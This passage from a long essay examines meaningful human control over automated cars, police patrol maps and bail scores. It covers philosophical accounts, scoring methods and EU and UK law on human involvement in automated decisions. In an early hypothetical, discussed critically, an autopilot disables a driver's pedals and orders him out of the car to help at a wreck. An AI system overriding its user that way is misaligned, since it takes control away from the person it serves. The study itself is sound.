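Mecacci and Santoni de Sio test the rules on two fictional drivers who come upon the same wrecked car. Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog and does not see the wreck. Her car swerves around it, because her intention to drive straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John is using the autopilot, sees the wreck and wants to drive past. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily advocating cars like John's, and that other rules could give more weight to individual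 freedom.

They argue that a car can respond to human reasons without understanding them in much the way people do, because the "system" includes people and roads as well as software. A traffic light already makes vehicles respond to a planner's reasons, and neither the light nor the car needs to understand them.

### A patrol map, a driverless taxi and a bail score

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning, but they work out the details only for weapons and cars. The conditionals can be turned into a test for each of the three civilian settings.

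For a patrol map, the tester asks whether the map would change if recorded arrests changed but crime did not. For example, two districts might each have 100 burglaries and 30 arrests a month. The police then move officers to the northern district, where arrests double to 60 while burglaries stay at 100. A map that divides patrols in proportion to arrests now sends two thirds of them north, although only half of the burglaries happen there. Arrests play the same role as snow did for the wolves. The Los Angeles points system failed in a similar way, because every police contact raised a person's score whether or not the person had done anything wrong.

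The tool modelled on earthquakes passes this test because it does not use arrests. But it does use calls for service, so the tester should also check whether the map would change if residents of one district started calling more often about the same number of burglaries. No map based on police records can pass the opposite test, which is to respond when burglaries rise but victims stop reporting them.

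Whether an arrest map fails also depends on its purpose. If a police chief only wants as many arrests as possible, a map of past arrests may track the chief's reasons rather well, but it fails as a tool for preventing burglary.

A driverless taxi has to respond to the reasons of its passenger, the company that operates it and the lawmakers who wrote the traffic rules. A tester can change one party's reasons at a time and see whose wishes the taxi follows. Four invented conflicts turn out as follows under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, if the company's standing policies count as more distant than one passenger's trip.

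| Conflict | What the taxi does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger wants to get out in a bus lane, where stopping is illegal | Drives on to the nearest legal stop | The passenger may have chest pains, and the programmed rule may lack an exception |
| The company wants the taxi to speed to its next customer | Keeps to the limit | None |
| The passenger wants the fastest route, the company a cheaper one | Takes the cheaper route | The company wins only because its policy is more distant |
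| The passenger says "turn left", but the stated destination is to the right | Turns right | The passenger may have changed their mind |

The law takes priority in both conflicts that involve it, which agrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want automated cars to obey all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions. The third conflict shows the weakness of the ordering. Engineers can't tell from how distant a reason is how much it ought to count, so someone still has to decide what a company may do against its passengers' interests.

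The tester asks whether a bail score responds to a fact that the judge finds decisive. Suppose a defendant missed a court date last year because she was in hospital, and the judge learns this at the hearing. If the tool only counts missed dates, her score is the same whatever the cause of her absence, so the score by itself does not track the judge's reason.

But the judge is part of the system too, so researchers should test the bail decision as well as the score. They could give judges the same case file with the same score, but include the hospital record in only half of the copies. If the judges who see the record release the defendant more often, the court responds to the reason even though the software does not. If both groups follow the score, the judge's presence has not restored tracking. The researchers should also change something that ought not to matter, such as the weekday of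 the arrest, and check that the decisions stay the same.

The judge's reasons may not be the only relevant ones. A legislature might tell judges to disregard certain excuses because judges had been accepting them from some defendants and not others. Under the two rules, the legislature would prevail over the judge. On the tracking account, this may be a gain in control, although someone who equates control with the judge's power to depart from the score would see it as a loss.

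### Four properties to design for

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translate tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work on. They illustrate these properties with an automated car and a hiring tool that scores video interviews.

A system should have an explicit moral operational design domain and stay within it. An ordinary operational design domain describes where a system can work, and the moral version adds where it ought to be used. For example, a court might find an algorithm's score good enough to decide which defendants should get a reminder of their court date, but still rule out using it to detain anyone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree about morals and nobody can put numbers on everything that matters. They therefore want humans to decide when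 to depart from the boundaries and whether to use AI in a given context.

People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A dangerous mismatch arises when the driver believes the car is in charge but its software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, the employer, the applicant and the software may each represent "teamwork" differently.

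A person should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who signs off on the hiring tool's recommendations without examining them has the authority to reject them but does not know enough to do so sensibly. This property includes much of what Sterz and colleagues require of the supervising person, so a designer who adopts the tracking account cannot ignore the people working with the system where the design relies on them.

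Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and the decisions of humans who know they are responsible. People should be aware of their responsibility when they make a morally significant decision (the forward link), and an investigator who starts from an outcome should be able to readily identify the decisions that led to it (the backward link). Organisations therefore have to record decisions about design, use and policy. For a bail tool, the records would show who set the cut-off for "high risk" and why. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

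They consider some degree of each of the four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but even all four together may not be sufficient. They leave open how much of each property is enough in a given setting.

### Rating a car

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have also tried to measure control. For the tracing condition they use an "evaluation cascade", which Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe. Assessors give each person involved a rating on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for four aspects:

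- A: operational control of the vehicle
- B: human involvement
- C: ability to understand and use the system
- D: understanding of one's own moral responsibility for it

For each aspect, the assessors keep the highest rating that anyone receives. The final score is the lowest of these four maxima:

score = min(max A, max B, max C, max D)

A high rating on one aspect therefore cannot make up for a low rating on another. In a trial application to a car that a human or a computer can drive, the first two aspects scored 5 and 4 out of 5, but the last two scored 2 each, so the final score was 2. Someone was clearly operating the car, but nobody understood well enough how it worked or what their own responsibility for it was.

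The formula is flawed because the maximums for C and D may come from different people. In a hypothetical case, the first two aspects score 5.

| | C: understands the system | D: understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The cascade gives this car a perfect 5, although it has the split between knowledge and responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a responsibility gap. To match the tracing condition, assessors would have to take the lower of C and D for each person and then use the highest of those scores, which would give the car a 1.

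For the tracking condition, the Delft researchers built a mathematical model of an automated car that gradually learns how to overtake a cyclist on a city street. In the model, the car adjusts its behaviour towards two human reasons, safety and arriving on time. The model shows that engineers can use tracking as a design target, at least in a narrow case. But the researchers had to make many assumptions and left out influences they could not yet put into equations, such as the effect of a society's values on how much risk it accepts.

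### Which reasons, and whose?

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves someone to act, and a normative reason is one that really counts in favour of acting. A driver who is late may have a motivating reason to speed past a school but no good normative one. Veluwenkamp thinks others who work with the theory have meant motivating reasons, or something close to them. He argues that control requires a system to track normative reasons, and that a design that tracks the wrong kind is morally problematic.

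The Delft work supports his reading of the debate. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count all of an agent's intentions, goals and plans as reasons. They also report preliminary evidence that drivers' intentions do not always match their behaviour, which makes even motivating reasons hard to identify.

The choice between motivating and normative reasons matters most when someone uses a system for bad ends. The commander's weapon tracks her motivating reasons, but her wish for military advantage does not justify an unlawful attack. If only normative reasons count, it is much harder to say that the weapon is under control. Defenders of the theory would then have to either give up the idea that a system can be under full control and still do wrong, or explain the commander's guilt by tracing alone.

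Veluwenkamp also argues that if tracking is to help show who is responsible, different people must have different reasons. This makes the theory incompatible with some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, on which normative reasons are the same for everyone. On those theories, a car that tracked the driver's reasons would also track the manufacturer's and any bystander's. He describes several ways the theory's supporters could respond.

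A more political criticism concerns the word "relevant". Whoever decides which reasons are relevant largely decides what the system will do, and the technical language of tracking can hide that choice. A police department could declare that the relevant reasons are those of its own commanders, test its map against them and announce that the map is under meaningful human control, all without giving the residents of the flagged squares a say.

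Supporters of the theory accept that someone has to choose which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this means choosing the norms and values the system should follow, and that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree on whether a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the choice a decision for society, which nobody should standardise once and for all. These replies leave the theory without an answer to the question that matters most to those residents. The theory can still be useful to them if the department has to write down whose reasons it chose, because they can then contest that specific choice.

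Even when people agree on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not support a single decision. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. A judge may have good reasons to release a defendant who cares for her children, good reasons to detain her to protect a witness, and no common scale for weighing them. A tool would then respond to some of the judge's reasons whether it recommended release or detention.

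Scott Robbins doubts that "meaningful human control" has a single meaning. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a notice from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, lists questions he raises. Which humans count? Must the control itself be meaningful, or must people keep control over the things that are meaningful in life? Do designers, operators, subjects and governments each have the control they need? Is the human controlling the training data, the inputs or the outputs?

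On the tracking account, the answer to the last question is the whole system of people, machines and rules. The account is less useful for understanding the subject's control. A bail system could track the reasons of legislators and judges perfectly even if the defendant had no way to correct a false record.

### Checking whether the conditions hold

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system's responsiveness be demonstrable and verifiable. This is difficult because the conditionals concern situations that have not happened, and a tester can try only some of them. A tester can expose the wolf classifier by varying the background, but a classifier that relies on a feature nobody thinks to vary will keep passing its tests.

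Police maps and court scores are the easiest to test in this respect, since an analyst with access to the software can easily alter the records and run it again. But the analyst can only alter what the records contain, and no record shows how much crime really took place. Engineers can put a car through many simulated conflicts, though a simulation leaves out whatever its designers did not foresee. Tracing, by contrast, requires assessors to judge what people understand and whether they feel responsible, and these judgements remain subjective even after the cascade turns them into numbers.

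Failed tests are therefore more informative than passed ones. An analyst might add arrests to one district's data and change nothing else. If the patrols move there, the map depends on arrests. If they don't, the analyst has ruled out one irrelevant influence and still has to test for the others.

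## Control as a person's own judgement in each case

Some lawyers and philosophers would object to letting a bail tool decide who goes to jail even if it passed every possible tracking test. They believe that the state owes people a decision by another person who has considered their particular case and can answer for the result. On this view, human judgement has value beyond catching errors, so a more accurate machine would not remove the objection.

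### Individual justice

Individual justice is the idea that each person deserves to be judged on the facts of their own case. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) distinguishes it from individual fairness, a standard in computer science that requires a model to treat similar people similarly. A model can meet that standard and still fall short of individual justice, because it assesses each person using data about what happened to similar people.

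Adding more data to a scoring tool does not ensure that it covers the facts that matter in each case. A tool that uses only age, arrests and employment must give the same score to two unemployed men of 22 with two arrests each for assault, even if one of them was protecting his mother from a violent stepfather both times. The developers could add an input for this, but the next defendant will have a different history that they did not foresee. A judge who hears about the stepfather can also decide whether that fact makes the man less dangerous, less to blame, or both.

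Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms are changing what it means to be a person before the law. Courts have traditionally gained credibility by carefully evaluating the individual, but an algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population. A court that treats a score as knowledge about the defendant confuses a population pattern with an evaluation of that person.

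In policing, the argument is about dignity. Warso (2022), in *Human rights requirements for person-based predictive policing*, identifies objectification as the most fundamental human rights objection to forecasts about individuals. She cites a joint opinion in which the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board said that having a computer classify people's future behaviour independently of their own free will affects human dignity, and called for an EU ban on such systems. A burglary suspect can reply that he was somewhere else, but a man whom the police visit because of his age and address has nothing to deny, and he may never do what the forecast predicts.

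Human Rights Watch accepts that a well-trained algorithm might sentence more rationally than a hungry, angry or prejudiced judge, but says that it offends human dignity to relieve the judge of responsibility for taking away years of someone's liberty.

These arguments apply to people as well as software. An officer who stops a young man because young men in that street often cause trouble is also judging him by other people's behaviour. A decision by an officer or judge therefore meets the standard of individual justice only if they examine the particular case.

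### Sentencing as condemnation

*Justice by Algorithm*, a paper on criminal sentencing, gives an argument that would hold even if the software were as good as a competent judge. A sentence fixes a punishment and also condemns the crime by expressing how wrong it was. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that this condemnation distinguishes punishment from a penalty such as a parking fine. It also matters to victims, who learn from it whether their community takes their rights seriously. *Justice by Algorithm* locates condemnation in the act of sentencing, so people can accept the argument whether they justify prison itself by deterrence or by desert.

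The paper compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs the relevant factors and chooses each sentence herself. Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, whose sentences are as good as hers. Joe is free to ignore the program, and it would be reasonable to ask him why he relies on it, but he could not explain why one burglar got four years and another two. If the program had a hidden racial bias, the biased sentences would reveal nothing about Joe's values. Joe's sentences are not his own in the way Judy's are, so when he hands down a long one, he is not expressing the view that the crime was especially bad.

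*Justice by Algorithm* considers it too narrow to require that judges have meaningful control over every sentence, partly because judges may be unable to understand a complex program and may trust it too much even if they can. Accepting control by any human would be too broad, because a programmer at a private company may disapprove of burglary without expressing the community's disapproval. The paper therefore proposes "meaningful public control", under which responsibility for every sentence must lie with agents who have the standing to act for the political community.

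Those agents could be judges or officials at a public agency that designs the software. Company staff could also qualify if democratic bodies controlled their work closely enough, for instance through strict contract specifications. A secret commercial tool such as COMPAS would have difficulty meeting this condition. Machine learning creates another problem, because no official writes the rules the model applies. The agency could be responsible for the sentences only if it could find out how the model arrives at them.

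Public control gives the defendant less than individual justice does. An agency could finish its program years before the crime and never hear of the defendant. It would then have only a view about armed burglary in general, so it is doubtful whether it would be condemning anyone in particular. The paper quotes Robert Nozick's idea that punishment tells criminals "this is how wrong what you did was", and that message seems to require a sender who knows what the criminal did.

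The argument also covers only sentencing, because a bail defendant has not been convicted and a person on a police list may have done nothing to condemn. Even at sentencing, the state may lack the standing to condemn if it shares the blame for the conditions that led to the crime, as the philosopher Tommie Shelby has argued. *Justice by Algorithm* replies that public control would at least make this contradiction easier to see than leaving the decision to a company's opaque software would.

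Judges can use software and still exercise their own judgement. The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule* (2024) mentions an English appeal judge who had ChatGPT summarise a complex area of law and used the summary after satisfying himself that it was accurate. He could use it this way because he was able to check it. The commentary also mentions predictive models in British government plans, such as forecasts of violence in custody. These are harder to check because nobody can confirm in advance whether a prisoner will become violent.

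### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the possible justifications for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all. He first points out that people are already involved in machine decisions, because they choose the training data, the inputs and the goal. The demand is therefore for a human at a particular moment, after the machine has produced its result.

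Huq illustrates the appeal of this demand with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq agrees that the case is troubling but thinks it misleads, because it directs attention to one error instead of how many errors the whole system makes. Machines often make fewer errors than people at the same task, and he cites evidence that human overrides tend to add errors overall.

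Huq doubts that the law could solve the problem by limiting human review to people who lose, because people with bad claims will appeal too. In an invented example, a tool refuses a benefit to 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of the 50 appeal, and so do 200 of the 950 who were rightly refused. If the reviewer accepts 90% of the good appeals and 20% of the bad ones, the review corrects 36 errors and creates 40, leaving 54 errors instead of 50. But only 14 people are now wrongly refused, so a legislature that cares most about people in need might still want the review. Huq would reply that money for undeserving claimants could have gone to needy ones, and that in bail cases a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime.

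He also questions whether human decisions are more dignified. Standing in front of a powerful stranger who ranks you within minutes can be humiliating, and a machine does not dislike anyone. Many defendants find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Some people may want a human to decide because they hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to it.

Huq also rejects the argument from individual justice, at least for predictions. Like Nozick, he distinguishes a belief that would change if the facts changed from one that only fits the odds. A laptop owner holds the second kind if he guesses that his screen is blue now because it is blue nine-tenths of the time. Huq accepts that the difference can matter when a court decides what somebody did. If courts convicted people on statistics alone, obeying the law would do less to keep people out of prison, so punishment would deter less. But a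 bail decision concerns the future, which nobody can see, so he finds no general reason to prefer evidence about the individual there.

Huq wants a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, which would require sound training data and respect for due process, privacy and equality. When a tool is faulty, he would rather have experts audit and repair it for everyone than have officials correct its decisions one appeal at a time. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) agrees, arguing that any right to a human decision must rest on a comparison of how well humans and machines decide.

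### The reply

The comparison assumes that people and machines are answering the same question. According to Solove and Matsumi (2024), automated systems often rely so heavily on what can be counted that the decision itself changes. A tool may be better than a judge at estimating a defendant's chance of missing court. Whether a 30 per cent chance justifies jailing a father of three for two months is a moral question, which more accurate estimates do not answer. Solove and Matsumi say that algorithms are not yet ready for such questions and may never be.

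Huq largely agrees. He thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, which he says rules them out for many of the things courts do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which decisions are predictions. Huq counts bail as one, but a bail decision also depends on how much risk the public should accept. Even a legislature that sets this level openly cannot foresee every defendant's circumstances, such as being a father of three, and a defender of individual justice would leave the unforeseen cases to a judge.

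His argument is stronger where the law fixes the relevant facts. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, a claimant gains nothing by telling an official about other circumstances, although someone still has to correct a false record. The argument is weakest for sentencing, where the judge must assess blame for a past act and comparing accuracy does not address who condemns the offender.

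Solove and Matsumi's reply does not support every kind of human involvement, however, because they also say that humans often review algorithmic output badly. *The right to human decision* distinguishes the rights to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of machine decisions, and to keep machines out of certain decisions entirely. Huq's objections count most against the right to contest, which is the cheapest of the three to provide. If human judgement matters for its own sake, a defendant has more reason to want a judge who decides without the score than an official who glances at the score afterwards.

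### Why cars are different

This view places almost no requirements on a car. A braking system has to detect pedestrians, but their character and past are irrelevant, and the car should brake for everybody. Nobody has to listen to pedestrians before the car avoids them, and a collision is not a judgement against the person hit. Road users are entitled to a safe car, and a human decision about each of them would come too late to help.

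This view becomes relevant when someone uses a car's data to judge a person. An insurer might cancel a policy because software rated the owner's driving as dangerous, or a prosecutor might use the same rating after a crash. The owner could reasonably ask for a person to consider why she braked hard.

### Article 22 and its equivalent for the police

A law that requires a human decision needs some way to tell whether the person judged the case or merely signed off on it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool planned in Nevada that is meant to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool reads the hearing transcript and evidence, and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee has full authority to disagree, but must then revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy,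 whereas agreeing takes only a signature.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

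The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, since an organisation would only need someone to approve each decision without reviewing it. European data protection authorities have therefore said in guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The GDPR does not apply when the police process data to prevent or investigate crime. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, and it also covers criminal courts. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive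 data such as ethnicity or health. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability.

Huq reports that in the *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin court said a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge can comply by stating that other factors mattered, and an appeal court would find it hard to check whether they did.

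### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this difficulty in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

The EU court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU court feared a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted. The lender might avoid Article 22 by involving an employee, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, would not be covered because it had not refused the loan.

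The judgment focuses on the influence of the score rather than on the person who signs. This makes it harder to evade the law by adding a nominal reviewer. An employee might spend ten minutes on every application and still draw strongly on the score. But the court did not say how strong the influence has to be, and lenders who follow a good score because they have examined it carefully may look much like lenders who follow it blindly.

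### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The UK has relaxed its rules while making the test for human involvement more explicit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

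Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. It must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, calls this a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that stricter rules remain for special category data, which includes data about health and ethnicity.

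The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance released for consultation on 31 March, explains how organisations can work out whether the new articles apply to them. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* summarises the test as three questions: does the system make a decision about a person, is the decision significant, and does it lack meaningful human involvement? The ICO proposes defining "decision" broadly to cover conclusions as well as outcomes, so a label such as "high risk" could well qualify.

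For recruitment, Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the requirement as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

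Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 set parallel rules for the police (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). They use the same phrase, "no meaningful human involvement", but cover only decisions with adverse effects. If a decision relies on sensitive data, the police need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. The police can withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect may therefore get a real human judgement only after the police have acted, and without knowing about it.

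### The AI Act's ban on prediction from profiles

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. This limits what police may predict, whoever makes the final decision. The recitals list nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the examples of such characteristics. They base the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the state should judge people on their actual behaviour.

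The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "already" means that the facts must come first, so police may use software to help evaluate a witness statement but may not start with a profile and look for a reason afterwards.

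In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets the word "solely" to mean that a developer cannot escape the ban by adding a trivial fact to a profile. Any other elements in the assessment must be real, substantial and meaningful. The Commission also says that forecasts about places fall outside the ban in principle, because they do not assess individuals. Systems that predict offending on a broader basis remain lawful but count as high-risk, so the oversight rules in Article 14 will apply to them.

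### Thirty seconds

Suppose police software labels a 22-year-old man "high risk" for serious violence based on his age, his address, his friends' criminal records and how many times officers have stopped him. Nobody suspects him of a particular crime. An officer who has never met him reads the label and a one-line summary, and clicks "confirm" after 30 seconds. Officers then visit his home and stop him more often.

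| Test | What it asks | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Did a person consider his particular case? | No |
| Public control of sentencing | Does a public agent control the condemnation? | Does not apply, since nobody is sentencing him |
| Huq's alternative | Is the tool well calibrated? | Unknown; the officer's click is no evidence either way |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Is a significant decision solely automated? | Does not apply to this police work |
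| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Is an adverse or significant police decision solely automated? | Probably yes, so unlawful unless a law authorises it with safeguards |
| SCHUFA | Does the user draw strongly on the score? | Yes if officers nearly always confirm, but the ruling concerned the GDPR |
| UK police provisions | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Probably not, so he is owed safeguards |
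| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Does the prediction rest solely on profiling or traits? | Probably yes, so banned |

The same click could therefore be illegal in France but lawful in England, where the police would owe the man safeguards but might be able to postpone them. Both the Directive and the British provisions also leave open whether extra visits and stops affect him seriously enough for the rules to apply.

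The tests diverge further if the facts change. If the officer spends an hour on the case, talks to the man's probation officer and is willing to reject the label, her involvement is probably meaningful under British law and the Directive. The AI Act may still prohibit the software, because her review does not supply a verifiable fact linked to a crime. If she spends only 30 seconds, but detectives already have a witness and a fingerprint connecting the man to a stabbing and use the software to support their assessment, the exception in the AI Act probably applies, although her involvement may still not be meaningful.

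His criminal record is harder to assess. A conviction for assault is objective, verifiable and linked to a crime, but the crime is over and he has served his sentence. It is unclear how far the conviction can support a prediction of another offence without becoming just another item in his profile. A previous stop that found nothing is even weaker evidence, because it records only what the police did.

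It is also unsettled whether SCHUFA extends to the police. Article 11 is worded much like Article 22, which supports reading them the same way. But the court was worried that two separate companies could each avoid responsibility, whereas a police force may both produce the label and act on it. British courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

None of these laws sets a minimum time. An officer who had interviewed the man that morning might need only 30 seconds to see that the label was wrong, while one who had never met him could study the entry for ten minutes and learn nothing the software had not used.

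## Control as a task for institutions

The officer who confirmed a "high risk" label in 30 seconds did not choose the software, the records it uses or the score that counts as "high risk". Spending an hour on the file would not have given her a say in those choices. Some scholars conclude that control belongs mainly to the organisations that decide whether to have such a system. Those organisations have to exercise it before anyone uses the system and again when they check the results.

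### Too much for one person

An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks those staff to check its predictions. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that judging a prediction takes more skill than making one. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

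In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk on decision-support systems, Himmelreich (2026) argued that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow a system's advice less when it would help them most. He proposed that decision-makers commit in advance to deferring to the system, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Those who see control as a task for institutions need not go that far, but they agree that people should work out how far to trust a system before they have to make a decision with it.

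Even a perfectly alert officer would miss patterns of error that show up only across many cases. Suppose a tool wrongly labels 10 per cent of the men it assesses in one district and 5 per cent in another. An officer who handles 40 men from each district in a year can expect about four mistakes from the first and two from the second, though she may never learn that they were mistakes. A gap that small could easily be chance. If the whole force handles 4,000 men from each district, its analysts can find about 400 mistakes in the first and 200 in the second, a gap far too large to be chance.

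Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But he finds that the vast majority of research points to the opposite conclusion.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected documents that tell people how to oversee government algorithms. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read academic articles and news stories, and looked for material from the vendors and managers of controversial American risk tools for criminal justice and child welfare. This gave him 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about the risk tools. He sorted them by their central principle.

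| Approach | Documents | What it requires | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20, all proposed or enacted laws | Some human involvement, or safeguards such as human review afterwards | A nominal reviewer satisfies the wording, and most high-stakes government decisions already involve a human |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14, including all ten on the risk tools | A human who is free to depart from the output | People often reject good recommendations and follow bad ones |
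| Require "meaningful" human input | 7, mostly guidance | Authority to disagree, understanding of the system, and attention to all relevant information | No document defines "meaningful", and these abilities are either very hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions |

The sample was not random, so the numbers do not show how common each approach is worldwide. The objections depend on whether people can do what policymakers expect of them, not on these numbers. Green's first criticism is that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do it.

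Green's second criticism is that people may accept a bad tool because of a safeguard that does not work. In *Loomis*, his example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. But there is no reason to use a score that only confirms the sentences judges would have given anyway, and if the score is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, so the court's defence no longer applies. Green thinks that a court that doubts a score's accuracy should keep it from judges until it is better, instead of trusting them to discount it. Similarly, he thinks that if staff constantly have to override a tool, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

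Later work supports this second criticism. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes limited evidence that oversight reduces risks, but strong evidence that a human's presence makes people more willing to adopt AI. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decision-making but decreased its accuracy.

Human oversight also gives managers someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief called the investigation sloppy and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and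 the companies more responsible because they put the system into use. The EDPS likewise warns organisations not to use a human in the process to deflect accountability for their systems' decisions.

Regulators have started to close one of these loopholes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a company cannot take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class by adding a person who cannot in practice overturn its output.

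### Written reasons, then public approval

Green wants governments to replace this reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify the choice in writing. It should reject any tool that violates fundamental rights, is unsuited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even if a human would supervise it. An agency that plans to rely on human oversight must show that the oversight works and that people decide better with the tool than without it. If this evidence doesn't exist, the agency must produce it by testing people and the algorithm together.

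In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and it may not use the tool until the public has had a chance to review the document and has approved it through a democratic process.

Under these rules, the police force that used the "high risk" label would have had to compare officers who saw the label with officers who did not. If those who saw it confirmed almost every case within 30 seconds and were no better than the others at choosing whom to visit, the force would have learned this before it visited anyone.

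The legal scholar Johann Laux sees much merit in this approach but doubts that agencies can always produce the evidence. Researchers can judge safety by the number of deaths and injuries, a benchmark that hardly anyone disputes. But people disagree about what makes a bail decision fair, so researchers cannot simply measure whether human oversight makes it fairer. A written justification could then make a contested moral choice look like a settled technical finding.

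### Laux's two kinds of overseer

Laux divides overseers by whether they can change a decision or only correct it afterwards. A first-degree overseer, such as a judge who consults a risk score before ruling on bail, has counterfactual influence, meaning the initial decision could have come out differently because of that person. A second-degree overseer acts later, for example by auditing a year of system logs or hearing an appeal. At Meta, content moderators decide whether certain posts stay up, and an Oversight Board reviews some of the decisions.

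The role of developers in oversight is harder to define. A developer who sets the threshold at which a driverless car brakes influences every later braking decision, although no human judges each one. Laux would give developers oversight duties case by case, where users could not otherwise oversee the system effectively.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses "overseer" more narrowly, for someone who is prepared to monitor a system, is in a position to do so, and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer in this sense is not a necessary step in every decision, so a judge who has to sign every order would not become an overseer by signing.

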